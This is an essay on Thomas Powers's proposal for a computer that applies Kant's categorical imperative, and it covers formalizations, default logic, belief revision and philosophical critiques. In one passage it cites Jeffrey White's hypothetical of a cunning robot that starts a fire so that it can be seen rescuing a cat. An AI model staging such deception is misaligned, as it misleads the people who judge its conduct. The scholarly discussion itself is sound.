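# Thomas Powers's "Prospects for a Kantian Machine": the categorical imperative as a formal test

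## What Powers proposed and what he asked of a machine

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines follow or reason about moral norms. One early question in the field was whether a computer could use a method of moral judgment that philosophers had already worked out. In *Prospects for a Kantian machine*, Thomas M. Powers (2006), a philosopher at the University of Delaware, asked whether a computer could use the categorical imperative, the central principle of Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy. Kant's first formulation, from 1785, is roughly that you should act only on a principle that you could also will as a law for everyone. Kant held that some principles fail this test on form alone, because they lead to a contradiction once everybody adopts them. Computers can look for contradictions, so a program might be able to run the check. Powers described what such a program would need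 and where it would run into difficulty, but he did not write one.

The six-page paper appeared in the July/August 2006 issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. Powers had presented its forerunner, *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005), at a symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence ("deontological" means concerned with duties). The forerunner already had the core idea, a consistency test that sorts actions. It also raised the worries that the test might be empty and that new information might overturn its conclusions. Powers's publication list (2023) shows that the 2006 paper was reprinted in two collections on machine ethics, one from Cambridge University Press in 2011 and one from Ashgate in 2016. A popular version, *Machines and Moral Reasoning*, appeared in *Philosophy Now* in 2009.

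Powers had been working on the subject for over a decade by then. In his doctoral dissertation, *Formalism in Kant's Ethics* (1994), he criticizes the common view that Kant's ethics is essentially a formal test on principles. He calls that reading "neither entirely accurate nor charitable" and builds formal models of the test in order to criticize them. In the machine papers, he therefore takes up an interpretation of Kant that he thought incomplete and asks whether a computer could run it, which is a separate question from whether Kant would have found it adequate.

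### Machine ethics in 2006

The same issue of the magazine carried an introduction to the field, *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006). It distinguished machine ethics, which deals with what machines themselves do, from computer ethics, which deals with what people do with computers. It opened with the example of driverless trains, which were already running at airports and on some metro lines. Somebody has to decide whether the software of an out-of-control train should take into account the difference between five workers on one track and a child on the other, and if so how.

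They described two broad ways to do this. In a top-down approach, designers encode an explicit ethical theory, and the program uses it to rank its options. In a bottom-up approach, designers encode no theory, and the machine acquires moral competence through learning algorithms, simulated evolution or something like a child's upbringing. Both approaches were represented at the 2005 symposium. The programme (AAAI, 2005) includes a mobile robot based on utilitarianism and a proposal to mechanize deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Another participant had trained a neural network to evaluate ethical decisions.

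Powers's proposal is top-down, and Allen and colleagues were doubtful about top-down approaches in general. They wrote that philosophers' principles often recommend incompatible actions or no action at all, and that some seem impossible to compute. They were hardly more confident about having machines learn ethics, since upbringing does not reliably produce good humans either. They also asked how an ethical theory can guide people if nobody can turn it into a program.

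### The categorical imperative and the false promise

A maxim is the principle a person acts on. A full statement of a maxim gives the circumstances, the act and the purpose. Kant's test applies to maxims rather than to actions alone, because the same action, such as handing over money, can come from different principles.

Kant's best-known example is a man who needs money and knows that he will never be able to pay it back. He considers borrowing it anyway, on a promise to repay. Laid out in steps, which are a modern reconstruction, the test goes like this:

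1. State the maxim. "When I need money and cannot repay it, I will promise to repay, in order to get a loan."
2. Universalize it, that is, rewrite it as a law that everyone follows. "Everyone who needs money and cannot repay it promises to repay, in order to get a loan."
3. Work out what the world would be like under that law. Promises to repay would be worthless as evidence, and lenders would know it. In Kant's words, people would "ridicule all such statements as vain pretenses".
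4. Ask whether the man can will his maxim and the law together. He cannot. His plan needs lenders who believe promises, and the law leaves none.

The lender's loss appears nowhere in this. The maxim fails because the man's plan depends on other people not doing what he does.

From this test a program could get the three traditional deontic categories: forbidden, obligatory and permissible. On the usual reconstruction, an action is forbidden if its maxim fails, obligatory if the maxim of leaving it undone fails, and permissible if neither fails. The false promise is forbidden, so being honest with the lender is obligatory. Asking a friend for a loan that you can and will repay is permissible, since everyone could do it and everyone could equally well do without. (Logicians often use "permissible" for everything that is not forbidden, which takes in the obligatory as well. With three separate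 boxes it has to mean "optional".)

Step 3 relies on the fact that lenders stop believing people who always lie, but this fact is not in the maxim. A person supplies it without noticing, while a computer needs a source for it, so Powers suggested adding what he called "buttressing" rules to the test.

### Why rules, and why Kant's rule

The abstract of the reprint by Powers (2011), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, gives the argument in two sentences. Unpacked, it has these steps:

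1. A rule-based ethical theory generates duties, or rules for action.
2. Rules are computationally tractable, meaning that a computer can work with them in a reasonable amount of time and memory.
3. So a rule-based theory is a good candidate for the practical reasoning of a machine.
4. Among such theories, Kant's first formulation offers a procedure that one can formalize.
5. So Kant's first formulation is a good place to start.

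Powers states step 2 more carefully in the body of the paper than in the abstract, writing that rules are tractable "for the most part". The qualification matters because Kant's test can take much more computation than applying a rule. To apply a rule, the program compares the condition with the facts and acts if they match, but Kant's test requires it to check whether a set of statements is consistent. Even when the statements use only "and", "or" and "not", no known method is fast on every large set. Logicians proved in the 1930s that once the statements also use "all" and "some", no program can settle the question in every case. A small stock of simply worded maxims would avoid most of these problems, but the claim that rules are tractable still supports a machine that follows rules much better than one that tests them.

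Step 4 singles out Kant. The Ten Commandments also supply rules that a computer could store, but they supply no method for deciding cases they don't mention. The universal-law test can, at least in principle, give a verdict on any maxim, so the designers don't have to write down a moral opinion on every act in advance.

The rival Powers had in view was utilitarianism, which he described as "essentially arithmetic". For each possible action *a*, the machine adds up the expected utility for every person *i* whom the action affects,

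U(a) = u₁(a) + u₂(a) + … + uₙ(a),

and picks the action with the largest total. Take the loan again, with invented numbers. If the lie is worth 10 to the borrower and costs the lender 6, and honesty leaves both at 0, the lie wins by 4. Raise the lender's cost to 12 and honesty wins. The sum is trivial for a computer. The trouble is in finding the numbers, because any action has, as Allen and colleagues put it, "essentially limitless consequences".

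The Kantian machine doesn't need those numbers, which is a real advantage, but it still has to make some predictions. In step 3 of the promise example, it has to work out what would happen if everyone lied to lenders, in a world nobody has observed. That forecast is much coarser than a utilitarian's, and it is easy for promising but may not be for other maxims.

Powers considered three views of how the test might work inside a computer. The first, mere consistency, has the program deduce verdicts directly from facts and look for a contradiction in the maxim. The second, commonsense practical reasoning, uses a nonmonotonic logic, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion, so rules can have exceptions. The third, coherency, has the program weigh a maxim against the others it already holds, using a logic like that of belief revision, which describes how to change a consistent set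 of statements when a new one conflicts with it. The paper's nine references reflect this approach, with five to Kant and his interpreters and four to works on logic.

### A simulacrum of deliberation

Powers wanted a machine that is ethical in itself. Such a machine must have "something like practical reasoning", and the reasoning must result in action that causes or avoids morally relevant harm or benefit. *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2011) opens with two easier cases that fall short of this standard. In the first, a person does good or evil with a tool, for example by using television to calm a riot or a hammer to kill someone. In the second, a programmer writes software that does good because the programmer meant it to.

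For Powers, the central question is only whether a machine could exhibit a "simulacrum of ethical deliberation". He did not think that achieving only a simulacrum would count against the machine, since a great many humans may do no better.

Powers's machine has to imitate deliberation, so a program with a stored list of approved actions would presumably not qualify, however well it behaved. But the machine doesn't have to be a moral agent, with consciousness, free will or good intentions. Allen and colleagues set a similar standard, artificial agents that act "as if" they were moral agents, and put off the question of whether such agents would really be moral agents. Powers later asked for even less. In *Incremental Machine Ethics: Adaptation of Programmed Constraints* (2011), he proposed adapting a machine's constraints step by step as it gains new abilities, and gave reasons for bypassing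 the broader questions about computer intelligence and autonomy.

Powers thought that machines should avoid weakness of will, the human failure to do what one has concluded one ought to do. Once a machine has reached its conclusion, he wrote, "the output will follow automatically". That is true of a program in which the moral verdict controls the output, but a computer need not be programmed that way. If another component can override the moral test, the result will look a lot like weakness of will.

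### The objection from freedom

Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, reject the idea of a Kantian machine and criticize the remark about weakness of will. They start from Kant's shopkeeper, who charges every customer, even a child, the same fair price because it is good for business. He does what duty requires, but not from duty, so his act has no moral worth. A programmed system, they argue, is in the same position at best. It conforms to duty because its programmer told it to, and it could not have done otherwise. Kant located freedom in a rational being's power to act independently of the causes that govern the natural world, and a deterministic program has no such power.

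Manna and Nath quote Kant's remarks on a "holy will" but understate the problem they raise for Powers. Kant thought that a perfectly good will, such as God's, necessarily follows the moral law, so "ought" does not apply to it. Imperatives are for beings who might fail to follow the law. Powers counts it as an advantage that the machine cannot fail to act on its verdict, but on Kant's view this means that the machine is not under an imperative at all.

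This is a strong argument that no program is a Kantian moral agent, and Benossi and Bernecker reach the same conclusion about robots in *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics*. But it doesn't rule out the simulacrum, because Powers never asked for moral worth. The shopkeeper's price is still the right price, and a program that reliably found the right price would have done what Powers wanted. Even Manna and Nath write that applying the categorical imperative doesn't make an act moral but shows whether a contemplated act is ethical. A program could show that without being free. Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, also defends Kantian alignment without moral agency.

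They also argue that the categorical imperative becomes a hypothetical one once somebody encodes it. A hypothetical imperative binds only those who have a certain goal ("if you want to be trusted, keep your promises"), and programs, they say, always run to achieve some goal of their makers or users. This confuses the reason for running the test with its result. If a bank installed the program purely to avoid lawsuits, the false promise would still fail the test, for the same reason as before.

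### Whether building one would be wrong

Ryan Tonkens raised a different difficulty in 2009. If engineers built a machine that was rational and free in Kant's sense, another of Kant's formulations would forbid treating it merely as a means. But the reasons people give for building moral machines all concern human ends, so the builders would break this rule by building one. They would also be asking the machine to obey rules that do not permit its own creation, which Tonkens called hypocritical. If the machine reasoned correctly, it would have to regard its own existence as "morally abhorrent". If the engineers instead built a machine that could only follow its rules, it would have no free will, and the project would be anti-Kantian from the start.

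In *Autonomous Reboot*, Jeffrey White replies that Tonkens leaves out conscience, which for Kant judges whether a person has acted rightly. White sees no moral breach if the makers act in good conscience and let the machine live as an end in itself. He also takes up Laszlo Versenyi's 1974 argument that it doesn't matter what a moral agent is made of. If humans can further moral ends by making moral robots, refusing to do so neglects a natural gift, and nobody can will that neglect as a universal law. On this view, building Kantian machines is a duty.

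The first half of the reply is stronger, because Tonkens's charge depends on the makers' purposes, which could be different. The second half is weaker. Kant did think that people have a duty to develop their talents, but he left them latitude over which ones, so it doesn't follow that anyone must develop this one. Unlike White, Benossi and Bernecker hold that humans may stop robots from becoming moral persons. White accepts one drawback of the reply, which is that a machine that is free in Kant's sense is free to do wrong. Tonkens had said that machine ethicists do not want such a machine, and he was probably right.

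None of this applies to a machine that only simulates deliberation. It has no dignity to violate, and using it as a means is no worse than using a calculator. This assumes that people can tell simulated deliberation from the real thing. White doubts that behaviour alone would settle the question, since a cunning robot could start a fire to be seen rescuing the cat. Powers also remarks that many humans may only simulate deliberation, which doesn't make the distinction any clearer.

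One of the critics' remarks does bear on the modest target. Manna and Nath, citing the last page of Powers's paper, say that designers must fix some rules beforehand to get the imperative into a machine. A program that lacks freedom can still sort maxims correctly, but somebody has to word the maxims and supply the facts about lenders. If those choices already decide that the false promise fails, the programmer has determined the verdict and the test has contributed nothing.

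## Testing one maxim for contradiction

How much the programmer decides in advance depends on what the program needs besides the maxim. The simplest of Powers's three versions, "mere consistency", seems to need very little, since the program only looks for a contradiction in a single universalized maxim. Deontic logic is the usual formalism, as in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020), but the search for a contradiction uses ordinary logic, and deontic logic only supplies the final verdict (forbidden, permissible or obligatory).

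Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, point out that Powers gave no details of a formalization, so the notation here is a reconstruction. Write the maxim in three parts, as circumstances C, act A and purpose P. Its universal form is

for every agent x, if C(x) and P(x), then A(x).

Under this law, everyone in circumstances C with purpose P does act A. The program combines the law with the agent's plan, in which the agent is in C, has purpose P, and achieves P by doing A. If the combined statements contradict each other, the act is forbidden.

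### Three runs of the false promise

In Kant's example, the law is that everyone who needs money, cannot repay it and wants a loan makes a false promise. The borrower plans to make a false promise and get the loan.

Suppose first that the program has no other information. Then there is no contradiction, because all the statements could be true together, as in a village where all the villagers are broke, lie to the bank and get their loans. A person knows that no bank would behave like this, but the program treats "makes a false promise" and "gets the loan" as unrelated labels.

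Almost any maxim passes the test in the same way. If you replace "makes a false promise" with "poisons the banker", every villager can poison the banker and still get a loan without contradiction. A maxim fails only if its own wording is contradictory, such as locking the door and leaving it unlocked. The maxim of *not* making the false promise also passes, so the program classes false promising as optional. Without extra facts, the test is vacuous in this way, as Powers worried in 2005 that it might be.

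Now add two facts about lending:

1. If everyone who needs money makes false promises to repay, lenders stop believing promises to repay.
2. Lenders do not lend on a promise they don't believe.

The law and fact 1 imply that lenders do not believe the borrower. Together with fact 2, this implies that he gets no loan. But his plan was to get one, so the statements contradict each other and the false promise is forbidden.

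Neither fact mentions right or wrong. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, uses a similar fact, the "convention of trust", to get a computer proof that lying is prohibited. Even a fact this simple is hard to state exactly. If nobody needs money, it is trivially true that everyone who needs money lies, yet lenders have no reason to distrust anybody. So fact 1 has to add that plenty of people are in need. It also has exceptions. Forschler, in *From Supervenience to "Universal Law"*, notes that in a world of universal lying everyone might be extremely stupid, or cosmic rays might hit a lender's brain and make him believe the promise. The loan is therefore very unlikely but not impossible.

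The third run tests a harmless maxim, "When the sun is out, I will walk to work, to enjoy the weather." The maxim passes by itself. It fails when we add an arbitrary rule that if everyone walks to work in the sun, nobody enjoys the weather. The rule implies that the walker does not enjoy the weather, which contradicts his plan to enjoy it, so the program forbids walking to work. This derivation has the same form as the one about lenders, and the program cannot distinguish the sensible rule about lenders from the silly one about the weather.

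### Where the moral work goes

Powers's buttressing rules could be facts like the ones about lenders, but he also had subsidiary maxims in mind, and these may have moral content. If the programmer adds "nobody deceives a lender", the false promise fails the test immediately, but it fails because the programmer has forbidden it, not because the maxim was universalized.

The facts about lending are better, because people who disagree about morality can still check them. The program can also use them to judge cases the programmer never thought of, such as an insolvent company that borrows on a promise to repay. So Manna and Nath's remark about rules fixed beforehand doesn't imply that the designers fix every verdict. Still, the designers choose which facts to include. A program with many facts about lending and none about fishing will reject the false promise but accept a maxim of catching every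 fish in the sea.

Hegel made a related objection in 1803, about a man who considers keeping a deposit left with him. He argued that if everyone did this there would be no deposits, but that a world without deposits is not contradictory. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, answers that the contradiction is between such a world and the man's plan, since he means to use a deposit to get his money. The reconstruction supports her answer. The law and the two facts about lending are consistent with each other, so Hegel would be right if the program checked only those. The contradiction appears only when the program adds that the borrower gets his loan.

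### Three meanings of "contradiction"

Checking the law against the agent's purpose is one of three readings of Kant's contradiction test that Korsgaard distinguishes. All three give the same result for false promising, but they give different results for killing.

| Reading | What goes wrong if everyone acts on the maxim | False promising | Killing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logical | The act becomes inconceivable | Fails: there are no more promises to repay | Passes: people can still kill |
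| Teleological | The act or instinct no longer serves its natural purpose | Fails: promising no longer creates trust | Fails only if survival is on the list of purposes |
| Practical | The act no longer achieves the agent's own purpose | Fails: the borrower gets no loan | Fails for some purposes and passes for others |

The logical reading works for promising because promising is a practice, which exists only as long as people mostly follow its rules. Killing, however, depends only on the laws of nature. Korsgaard imagines mothers who kill babies that cry more than average at night, to get enough sleep. A world where every mother did this would be horrible but conceivable. Paul Dietrichson, who had raised a similar case, wanted to use Kant's second test for such cases. That test rejects maxims that one can conceive as universal laws but cannot will, such as never helping anyone. Korsgaard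 replies that in the *Groundwork* this test yields duties that allow some latitude, while the duty not to kill a child allows none.

The teleological reading needs a list of natural purposes, and Korsgaard objects that the agent may not share them. Someone who wants to die has no use for the instinct of self-preservation and can will a world where it doesn't work. To implement this reading in a program, somebody would have to write the list, and it would look a lot like a list of moral opinions.

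Korsgaard defends the practical reading, on which an immoral maxim defeats its own purpose once everyone acts on it. Her example is a man who is second in line for a job and considers killing his rival. If everyone who wants a job kills for it, somebody who wants his job will kill him, and he will lose it. Her argument assumes that wanting something includes wanting to be secure in having it. The practical reading also answers F. H. Bradley's complaint that nobody could universalize helping the poor, since there would be no poor left to help. The maxim passes because its purpose is to relieve poverty, and universal help would achieve that.

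The difficult cases are killing for revenge or out of hatred. The killer wants the victim dead, and he would achieve that even if everyone killed for revenge. Korsgaard admits that it is hard to find a contradiction here, but says that Kant's view fits a more common kind of wrongdoing, in which people make an exception of themselves. Forschler thinks this is clearly inadequate for a principle meant to be supreme. It is also inadequate for a program that has no other moral rule. Singh and Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, nevertheless both build on the practical reading, which requires facts about cause and effect but no list of natural purposes.

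### Can the test produce obligations?

On the usual reconstruction, an act is obligatory if the maxim of not doing it fails Kant's universalizability tests. Kahn argues in *Nary an Obligatory Maxim from Kant's Universalizability Tests* that if these tests were the only standard, no one would have to adopt any maxim.

Passing the test can't make a maxim obligatory, because too many maxims pass. Kahn's example is using hand sanitizer after petting dogs. "Always", "sometimes", "sometimes not" and "never" all seem to pass, and nobody can adopt all four. So Kantians usually derive obligations from maxims that fail. "Never help anyone" fails, so Barbara Herman concludes that we must adopt its opposite, "help some others sometimes". Kahn objects that this assumes everyone holds one maxim or the other, when somebody living in 300 BCE had no maxim for or against helping the Nazis.

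The test applies to an act done for a particular purpose, so one failed maxim doesn't give a programmer a verdict on the act itself. In standard deontic logic, if making the false promise is forbidden, not making it is obligatory. But a failed maxim shows only that making the promise for that purpose is forbidden. Similarly, if "I will not help, to save myself trouble" fails, it doesn't follow that I must help, because "I will not help this person, in order to carry someone else out of the fire" may pass. To show that helping is obligatory, the program would have to show that every maxim of not helping fails. Kahn had argued earlier that deriving positive duties would mean testing infinitely many maxims, which humans can't do, and a computer can't do it one maxim at a time either.

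Kahn also considers a weaker proposal, which limits the duty to someone who is deliberating between two maxims, one of which fails. This would suit a machine that chooses from a menu of options. He argues that the proposal gives the same maxim contradictory statuses. For instance, giving away a tenth of your income might be obligatory when the alternative is never giving anything, and optional when the alternative is giving a fifth. A machine could use both verdicts without contradiction if "obligatory" meant only "the one option on this menu that passed". But then whoever writes the menu decides what is obligatory. *Why positive duties cannot be derived from Kant's Formula of Universal Law* concludes that Hegel was at least half-right, since the formula may yield prohibitions but cannot yield positive duties.

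### Bad maxims that pass

Passing the test doesn't show that an act is permissible, either. One of Forschler's counterexamples is the maxim of always driving on the left to arrive safely. It passes because everyone would arrive safely if everyone did this. But a driver who acts on it in Chicago, where traffic keeps to the right, will probably kill someone.

Forschler thinks that Kant confused two kinds of universality. If W means "I will that" and Mx means "x follows maxim M", the difference is in the order:

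- W(x)Mx: I will that everyone in one world follows M together.
- (x)WMx: for each possible agent in any possible world, I will that this agent follows M.

Kant's formula tests W(x)Mx, which means willing that everyone act on the maxim, and driving on the left passes. It fails (x)WMx, which considers each possible agent separately, because one of those agents could be the only person driving on the left in Chicago. The maxim of doing exactly your share of the help that people need has the same problem. If ten people could help and only two do their share, most of the work stays undone.

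Some Kantians have told Forschler that nobody acts on such maxims, since sane drivers follow the local convention. He answers that this only shows that common sense is stricter than the test. The Kantians' reply is even less useful for a program, which has no common sense.

Forschler's dice example is a more serious problem for the test. The maxim is that every morning I roll six dice, and if they all come up six, I kill one person that day, provided I expect to gain from it. The chance of six sixes is 1 in 46,656. If eight billion people followed the maxim, there could be about 170,000 killings a day, but each person's risk of being killed would still be under 1% a year. Most people could expect to live long enough to profit from the maxim occasionally, so it doesn't defeat its own purpose. Forschler proposes asking how much a maxim lowers the probability that people achieve their rational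 ends, instead of whether it makes achieving them impossible. That is probably an improvement, but the machine would then need the kind of numbers that the Kantian approach was supposed to do without.

### Wording the maxim

All of this takes the maxim as given. Singh discusses a liar who chooses his own wording: "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." If everyone follows this maxim, only people called John Doe lie, so lenders still believe promises and he gets the money. Tailoring means wording a maxim so narrowly that a wrongful act passes. Singh lists it as a limitation of the program and says future work has to find rules for which circumstances are morally relevant. Banning names would not be enough, since "when I am wearing a green tie on the third Thursday of the month" works just as well. Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims for now, which prevents tailoring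 but also excludes legitimate circumstances, such as an emergency.

A Kantian can say that this was never John Doe's maxim, because he would have lied under any other name. That is a good answer for people, who act on some principle whether or not they describe it honestly, but a program's maxim may be only the text that somebody typed in. If the program also plans its own actions, the designers could delete a circumstance and see whether it still chooses the same act. If it does, the circumstance doesn't belong in the maxim.

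Some harmless maxims pass the test only if they are reworded, so forbidding all rewording, though simpler, would exclude them. The walker, for example, could add "if the pavements aren't crowded". According to Forschler, Korsgaard recommends this sort of common-sense qualification when a harmless maxim fails, while Herman rejects it because it would also let free riders' maxims pass.

Misleading descriptions of the act cause a similar problem. If the borrower describes what he does as "saying a few words to the bank", fact 1, which is about false promises, doesn't apply unless someone tells the program that these words are a false promise.

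Sanwoolu takes up the general objection, put by the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, that further facts can change whether an act is wrong. Causing someone pain is wrong, but it may not be if the pain is a legal punishment, and it is wrong again if the court convicted an innocent person. The categorical imperative can test a maxim for any of these cases, but it doesn't determine which facts the maxim should include. Sanwoolu answers that humans use practical judgment to revise a maxim to fit the case. For example, someone who has promised Toby $5,000 under duress can replace "always keep promises" with a maxim that makes an exception for duress. Language models lack practical judgment, but Sanwoolu thinks they have a functional equivalent in their underlying architecture, the transformer. A transformer weighs each word against the words around it, so a model can tell that "lies" means different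 things in "speak no lies" and "he lies down".

The evidence for this is a short exchange with Google's Gemini in 2024. Sanwoolu told Gemini that Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven and asked for Harry's maxim. Gemini suggested that Harry was willing to use the oven even though it wastes energy, and said that this could not be a universal law. Sanwoolu then asked for other possible maxims, and Gemini offered three. It said that using whatever appliances are available would probably fail the test, that using this oven because he can't afford a better one might pass or fail, and that using it just this once, while working towards something more sustainable, would probably pass.

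Sanwoolu counts Gemini's mention of what Harry can afford as sensitivity to a morally relevant fact, but concedes that Gemini only simulates moral judgment and that some of its reasoning was about consequences. A bigger problem is that Gemini produced four maxims for the same loaf of bread, with different verdicts, and nothing in the exchange shows which one was Harry's. A dishonest Harry could pick the one that passes. Language models have improved a lot since 2024 and can surely write more sensible maxims, but the ability to write many plausible maxims makes it easier to tailor one to pass. A better experiment would describe the same act in many ways, some of them self-serving, and measure whether the model settles on the same maxim each time.

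Sanwoolu also proposes training models on examples of how a Kantian agent forms and tests maxims. This might work, but whoever prepares the examples must first decide which facts belong in each maxim.

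## Handling exceptions and whole sets of maxims

Even with a well-worded maxim, the program needs facts to test it against, and few facts about people hold without exception. Ordinary logic has two expressions for quantity, "all" and "some", and neither fits. Lenders don't stop believing promises if some people break them, since some borrowers do so every day and banks go on lending. Lenders probably would stop if all people broke their promises, but that fact is nearly useless, because one honest borrower makes it inapplicable. Trust collapses somewhere in between, when many or most promises are false.

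Olson credits Powers with the point that the practice of promising survives occasional exceptions, which "all" and "some" cannot express. Olson hopes to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most" to a logic in which one false promise currently ruins trust in all promises. Duties have a similar problem. "Always keep your promises" is wrong in some emergencies, and "sometimes keep your promises" requires almost nothing. "Most" doesn't help much here, because someone who keeps most promises still needs to know whether to keep a particular one.

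This is why Powers's "commonsense" version of the test uses a nonmonotonic logic.

### Default rules

*Prospects for a Kantian Machine* cites the computer scientist Raymond Reiter, who introduced default rules in *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1980). A default rule yields its conclusion unless something known contradicts it. It has three parts:

prerequisite : consistency condition / conclusion

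The program draws the conclusion if it has established the prerequisite and the consistency condition does not contradict anything it already accepts. Usually the condition and the conclusion are the same statement, as when "Birds fly" becomes "x is a bird : x flies / x flies".

For a moral example, which is again a reconstruction, suppose Ruth has promised to meet a friend at noon. The program has one default:

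Ruth promised to go : Ruth should go / Ruth should go

Nothing contradicts "Ruth should go", so the program concludes that she should. We then add a strict rule that nobody has to keep an appointment in an emergency, and the fact that Ruth has come across an injured cyclist. Together these imply that it is not the case that Ruth should go. The consistency condition now fails, so the program withdraws its conclusion, even though the promise and the default rule are still there. This can't happen in ordinary logic, where whatever follows from a set of statements still follows when you add more.

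Defaults also suit the facts about lending. "Where most promises are false, a lender normally refuses" allows for Forschler's extremely stupid lender. But a programmer can't simply replace the strict facts with defaults, because Kant's test depends on finding a contradiction and default logic is designed to avoid them. Suppose the program has the universal law, the new default about lenders, and the borrower's plan, in which he gets his loan. The default would yield "he gets no loan", but this contradicts the plan, so the default's consistency condition fails and the program ignores it. In effect, the program treats the borrower as having found the stupid lender, and the false promise passes. Reiter proved that default rules never make a consistent set of facts inconsistent, so the problem isn't limited to this example.

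The program can avoid this by leaving the success of the plan out of the facts. It first works out what would normally happen to the borrower under the universal law, then compares the result with his purpose. A maxim fails if its purpose would normally go unfulfilled if everyone adopted it. This is weaker than a strict contradiction, but closer to how people reason about the example.

### Two duties and two answers

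The strict rule about emergencies settled Ruth's case in advance. Replace it with a second default, a duty to give aid:

someone is hurt : Ruth should help / Ruth should help

Add the fact that she can't do both, so it can't be true both that she should go and that she should help. If the program applies the promise rule first, it concludes that she should go. It follows that she is not required to help, so the aid rule no longer applies. If it applies the aid rule first, the promise rule no longer applies. There are two acceptable sets of conclusions, which Reiter called extensions:

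- Ruth should go, and it is not the case that she should help.
- Ruth should help, and it is not the case that she should go.

Most people would stop for the cyclist, but nothing in the logic favours that extension.

Standard deontic logic does worse, because its axiom that duties never conflict prevents it from representing Ruth's situation as a conflict. In *Rightful Machines* (2018), the philosopher Ava Thomas Wright explains what happens if we just delete the axiom. If an act and its omission are both obligatory, the logic lets us combine them, so it is obligatory to both do and not do the act. Anything follows from a contradiction, and whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory. Every act is therefore obligatory for Ruth, including robbing a bank.

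Default logic avoids this, but the program still needs a policy for when there are several extensions. Under a skeptical policy, it accepts only what is in all of them. It would then conclude that Ruth should either go or help, which is correct but doesn't tell her which to do. Under a credulous policy, it chooses one extension and acts on it, so someone has to specify how it chooses.

One popular way to handle exceptions is to give priority to the more specific rule. Penguins are birds, so "penguins don't fly" overrides "birds fly". *Toward Common Sense Ethic for Discreet Agents* applies this idea to lying, using the example of someone in occupied France hiding a friend from the Gestapo. A general rule requires telling the truth to everybody, but a narrower rule that makes an exception for some people overrides it.

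Wright thinks that a logic for law should not automatically give priority to the more specific rule. Suppose that killers should be punished, that all soldiers are killers, and that soldiers should not be punished. Applying the more specific rule would acquit every soldier, including one who had committed war crimes. In Ruth's case the method gives no result, because a promise is not a kind of accident, nor is an accident a kind of promise.

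### What exceptions cost in computation

Before applying a default, the program has to establish that something does *not* contradict what it accepts, which is often much harder than finding a contradiction. In a logic with "all" and "some", a systematic search will eventually find a proof of a contradiction if there is one, but may otherwise run forever. Reiter showed in 1980 that default reasoning in such a language is not semi-decidable, meaning that no program can be guaranteed to eventually confirm every correct default conclusion.

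This is awkward for Powers's claim that rules are tractable, since the rules he needed for exceptions are the harder kind to compute.

In practice, programmers restrict the language. Answer set programming, which Wright describes as an efficient machine implementation of nonmonotonic reasoning, uses rules of the form "conclude H if A is true and there is no proof of B". The software replaces each variable with the names of particular people and acts, then searches for the acceptable sets of conclusions, called answer sets. If the list of names is finite, the search always ends, though it can take a very long time. Each rule may or may not have an exception in a given case, so two rules give four combinations and twenty give over a million, though good software can skip most of them.

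The restriction also narrows "everyone" from all rational beings, as in Kant's test, to the people on the program's list. This hardly matters for the false promise, since the maxim fails even in a village of a few dozen borrowers and lenders.

### Judging maxims together

Maxims can also conflict in larger groups, and a program that tests them one by one will not notice. Suppose Ruth has three maxims:

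1. I do not reveal what people tell me in confidence.
2. I do not lie.
3. I do not mislead people with remarks that are literally true.

Anna has told Ruth in confidence that she is ill, and a friend asks Ruth how Anna is. Ruth could reveal the illness, lie, say something true but misleading ("she's been very busy"), or decline to answer. Her three maxims rule out everything except declining. She then considers a fourth maxim, "I always answer a friend's questions", which rules out declining. The four maxims are inconsistent in this situation, although any three of them are consistent and each might pass Kant's test by itself.

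Powers's "coherency" version would have to deal with cases like this, using a logic similar to belief revision. His source was *Knowledge in Flux* (1988) by the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, which describes three operations on a set of statements:

- Expansion adds a statement and everything that follows from it, without checking for conflicts.
- Contraction removes a statement, along with enough of the others that it no longer follows from what is left.
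- Revision adds a statement and keeps the set consistent. It does this by first removing the negation of the new statement and then adding the statement itself.

If the program only expands Ruth's set with the fourth maxim, it gets a contradiction. To revise the set, it first has to remove the conclusion that she declines to answer, which means giving up at least one of the first three maxims. For example, it can restore consistency by giving up only the third, in which case Ruth says that Anna has been very busy, or only the first, in which case Ruth tells the friend about the illness.

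Gärdenfors used a ranking, which he called epistemic entrenchment, to choose between repairs. Statements we are more reluctant to give up rank higher, and we give up the lowest-ranked ones first. The ranking has to meet some logical conditions. For example, a statement can't rank above something it implies, because giving up the implied statement means giving up the original too. But logical conditions like this don't settle whether keeping confidences matters more than not misleading a friend.

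Kant does supply a rough ranking. He distinguished perfect duties, such as keeping promises, from imperfect ones, such as helping others, which leave some latitude about when and how much to help. A programmer could rank all perfect duties above all imperfect ones. This ranking would not help Ruth with Anna's secret, because her first three maxims all look like perfect duties. It would settle the case of the cyclist, but badly, since Ruth would have to leave him in the road to be on time for her friend. Kantians have subtler answers to such cases, but they reach them by using judgment, which the ranking was supposed to replace. A finer ranking would have to come from the designers, a survey or training examples. The moral content would then enter through the ranking, much as it can through buttressing rules in the simpler test.

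Belief revision also suits beliefs better than maxims because, in Gärdenfors's theory, it always accepts the new statement. That makes sense when someone who believed it was dry sees rain. But proposing a maxim is not in itself a reason to accept it, so a moral test has to be able to reject it.

A program could instead reject any new maxim that conflicts with the ones it has. But then Ruth would have to reject whichever of her four maxims came last, and her morals would depend on the order in which she thought of them. This policy would also preserve a bad starting set. A gang whose maxims are to steal from outsiders and keep whatever it steals could reject "return stolen goods" as incoherent.

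Powers did not work out which policy the machine should follow. In *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi describe his idea of a machine that updates its system of maxims with another maxim, and say it is unclear how the machine could do this. They add that nobody had proposed an implementation.

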